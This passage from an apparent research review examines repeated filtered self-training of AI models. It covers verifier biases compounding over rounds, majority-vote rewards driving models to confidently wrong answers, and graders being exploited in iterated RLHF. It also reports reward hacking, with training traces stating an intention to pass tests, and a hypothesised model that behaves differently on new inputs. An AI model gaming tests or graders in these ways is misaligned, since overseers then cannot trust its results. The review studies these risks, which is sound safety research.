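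Corrêa and colleagues see a particular risk when users select outputs by sharing some and discarding others. Nobody has written down the reward implied by these choices, so developers cannot inspect it, and it could work against a model's safety training.

The best reply is that a shared end point matters only if the learner gets close to it. ReST-EM ran for three rounds, which would raise the probability of the better of the two graded answers from 10% to only 27%. Policies can also earn the same expected reward while behaving differently. With an exact yes-or-no check, conditioning keeps the correct solutions in their original proportions, though a policy that always wrote the same correct solution would satisfy REINFORCE's objective equally well. A few careful rounds of conditioning could therefore preserve much of the original model's behaviour.

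Neither argument shows what happens inside the network. Hubinger and colleagues worry that fine-tuning could repurpose the machinery a model uses to predict goal-directed people, so that it chooses the model's own outputs. Such a model might answer every training question as a conditioned predictor would and differ only on new ones. Neither the limits on probabilities nor experiments that only score answers to familiar questions can distinguish the two. Direct evidence would have to come from inside the network or from its behaviour in new situations.

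### Flawed tests over many rounds

In experiments, repeated training without selection mostly does not amplify a model's flaws. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, then trained each new model on its predecessor's unfiltered output. They counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points out of 100 above the first trained model's. Only 12 of 270 runs in which the models wrote free-form documents met this threshold. In another setting, a trait was amplified with 24 initial examples but decayed with 26. The general lack of amplification is roughly what the theory predicts, since exact refits with equal weights would leave a model unchanged.

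Roe and colleagues used DPO to favour the latest model's outputs over the initial model's. Traits grew reliably when each cycle continued from the last, but the growth mostly disappeared when every cycle started from the initial model's weights and used the initial model as the reference for its penalty. This is good evidence that a fixed starting point restrains repeated selection, although these runs favoured the model's own outputs rather than success at a task.

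*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), by contrast, cites a proof that repeated self-training steadily strengthens a learner's initial biases if the learner behaves like a Bayesian. This may be compatible with the findings of Roe and colleagues, who had planted their traits. A planted trait may fade because the model's older tendencies are replacing it.

Selection can amplify a bias that nobody intended. Ferbach and colleagues repeatedly retrained an image generator on its own pictures of ten kinds of object. In each round it made 50,000 images, and a simulated user kept 2,500, favouring those that a classifier labelled with the most confidence. The classifier was more confident about some kinds of object than others, so the ten kinds' shares of the output became increasingly unequal. When real images made up two thirds of the training mixture, the shares stayed roughly equal, and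 the average reward still rose before levelling off. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) warns that malicious users could exploit the same process to make a generator worse for everyone else.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses the long-run effect of repeated filtering in linear regression. If the verifier is unbiased and the amount of synthetic data grows suitably, the estimates approach the truth. With a slightly biased verifier, they can improve at first because filtering removes noise, then level off or get worse as the bias accumulates, so early gains are weak evidence that a verifier is unbiased.

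Corrêa and colleagues ran five rounds with a language model of four billion parameters. The model tried 1,000 puzzles in each of three planning domains, and a program reliably checked its plans. In each round, they trained it on the valid plans from all rounds so far, keeping only the shortest for each puzzle. The number of solved puzzles roughly tripled in two domains and rose fivefold in the third. These gains were on the same puzzles the model trained on, so they are better evidence of how strongly repeated selection can act than of how well the skill transfers. Corrêa and colleagues warn that a validator's biases might also accumulate over the rounds, but they did not test this.

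A direct test would plant a known flaw in the check, run many rounds of filtered fine-tuning, and compare the flaw's growth with and without a fixed starting point. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) comes close, but it uses simple loops over answer templates instead of full model training. A buggy checker rewarded the answers, and a strict one scored them separately. Repeated feedback amplified answers that only the buggy checker accepted.

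A flawed answer spreads faster the more often it passes relative to a correct one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, reports that one language model used as a verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers, and that other judges passed meaningless replies, such as a single symbol, up to 95.1% of the time. If one judge had both weaknesses, each exact round would multiply the odds of a meaningless reply against a correct one by 0.951/0.838, or about 1.13. From starting odds of one to a thousand, the meaningless reply would take 55 rounds to become as likely as the correct one, so an experiment with three or five rounds would hardly detect the change.

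Flaws can spread faster when the model's own answers define success. The method in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) rewards answers that match the majority of the model's answers to the same question. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such a reward drives the most probable answer towards certainty, whether or not it is right. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes an extreme case: after 846 training steps, a model gave the final answer 0 to unrelated science problems. In one of them, its reasoning correctly arrived at 68.4 grams before it answered 0. The answers still earned the full reward because they all agreed.

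*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines in three models trained with majority voting, while *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says it is still unsettled when such training works. These methods use reinforcement learning, so the results show what selection by a flawed test can do, but not how fast refitting to filtered samples would have the same effect.

Updating the grader between rounds can help. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), developers' preference data favoured biased answers, and early iterations of RLHF rapidly pushed their share towards 100%. Retraining the grader on comparisons from newer models had largely suppressed this growth by the fifth iteration, but answer quality also improved more slowly. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that models exploited the grader less as the grader improved over the iterations, though gains started to level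 off after three. Restarting from the original policy was the most robust choice but left less room for improvement.

A model can become more inclined to cheat even when a filter correctly removes every cheating solution from its training data. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal et al.) found this after training a model on its own non-cheating solutions, which it had written under a different prompt from the one used in training. Half of the reasoning traces in the training data mentioned a test case, and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. The filter judged only the solutions, so the model may also have learned the preoccupation with tests in the reasoning. Whether further rounds would strengthen this preoccupation is an open question.
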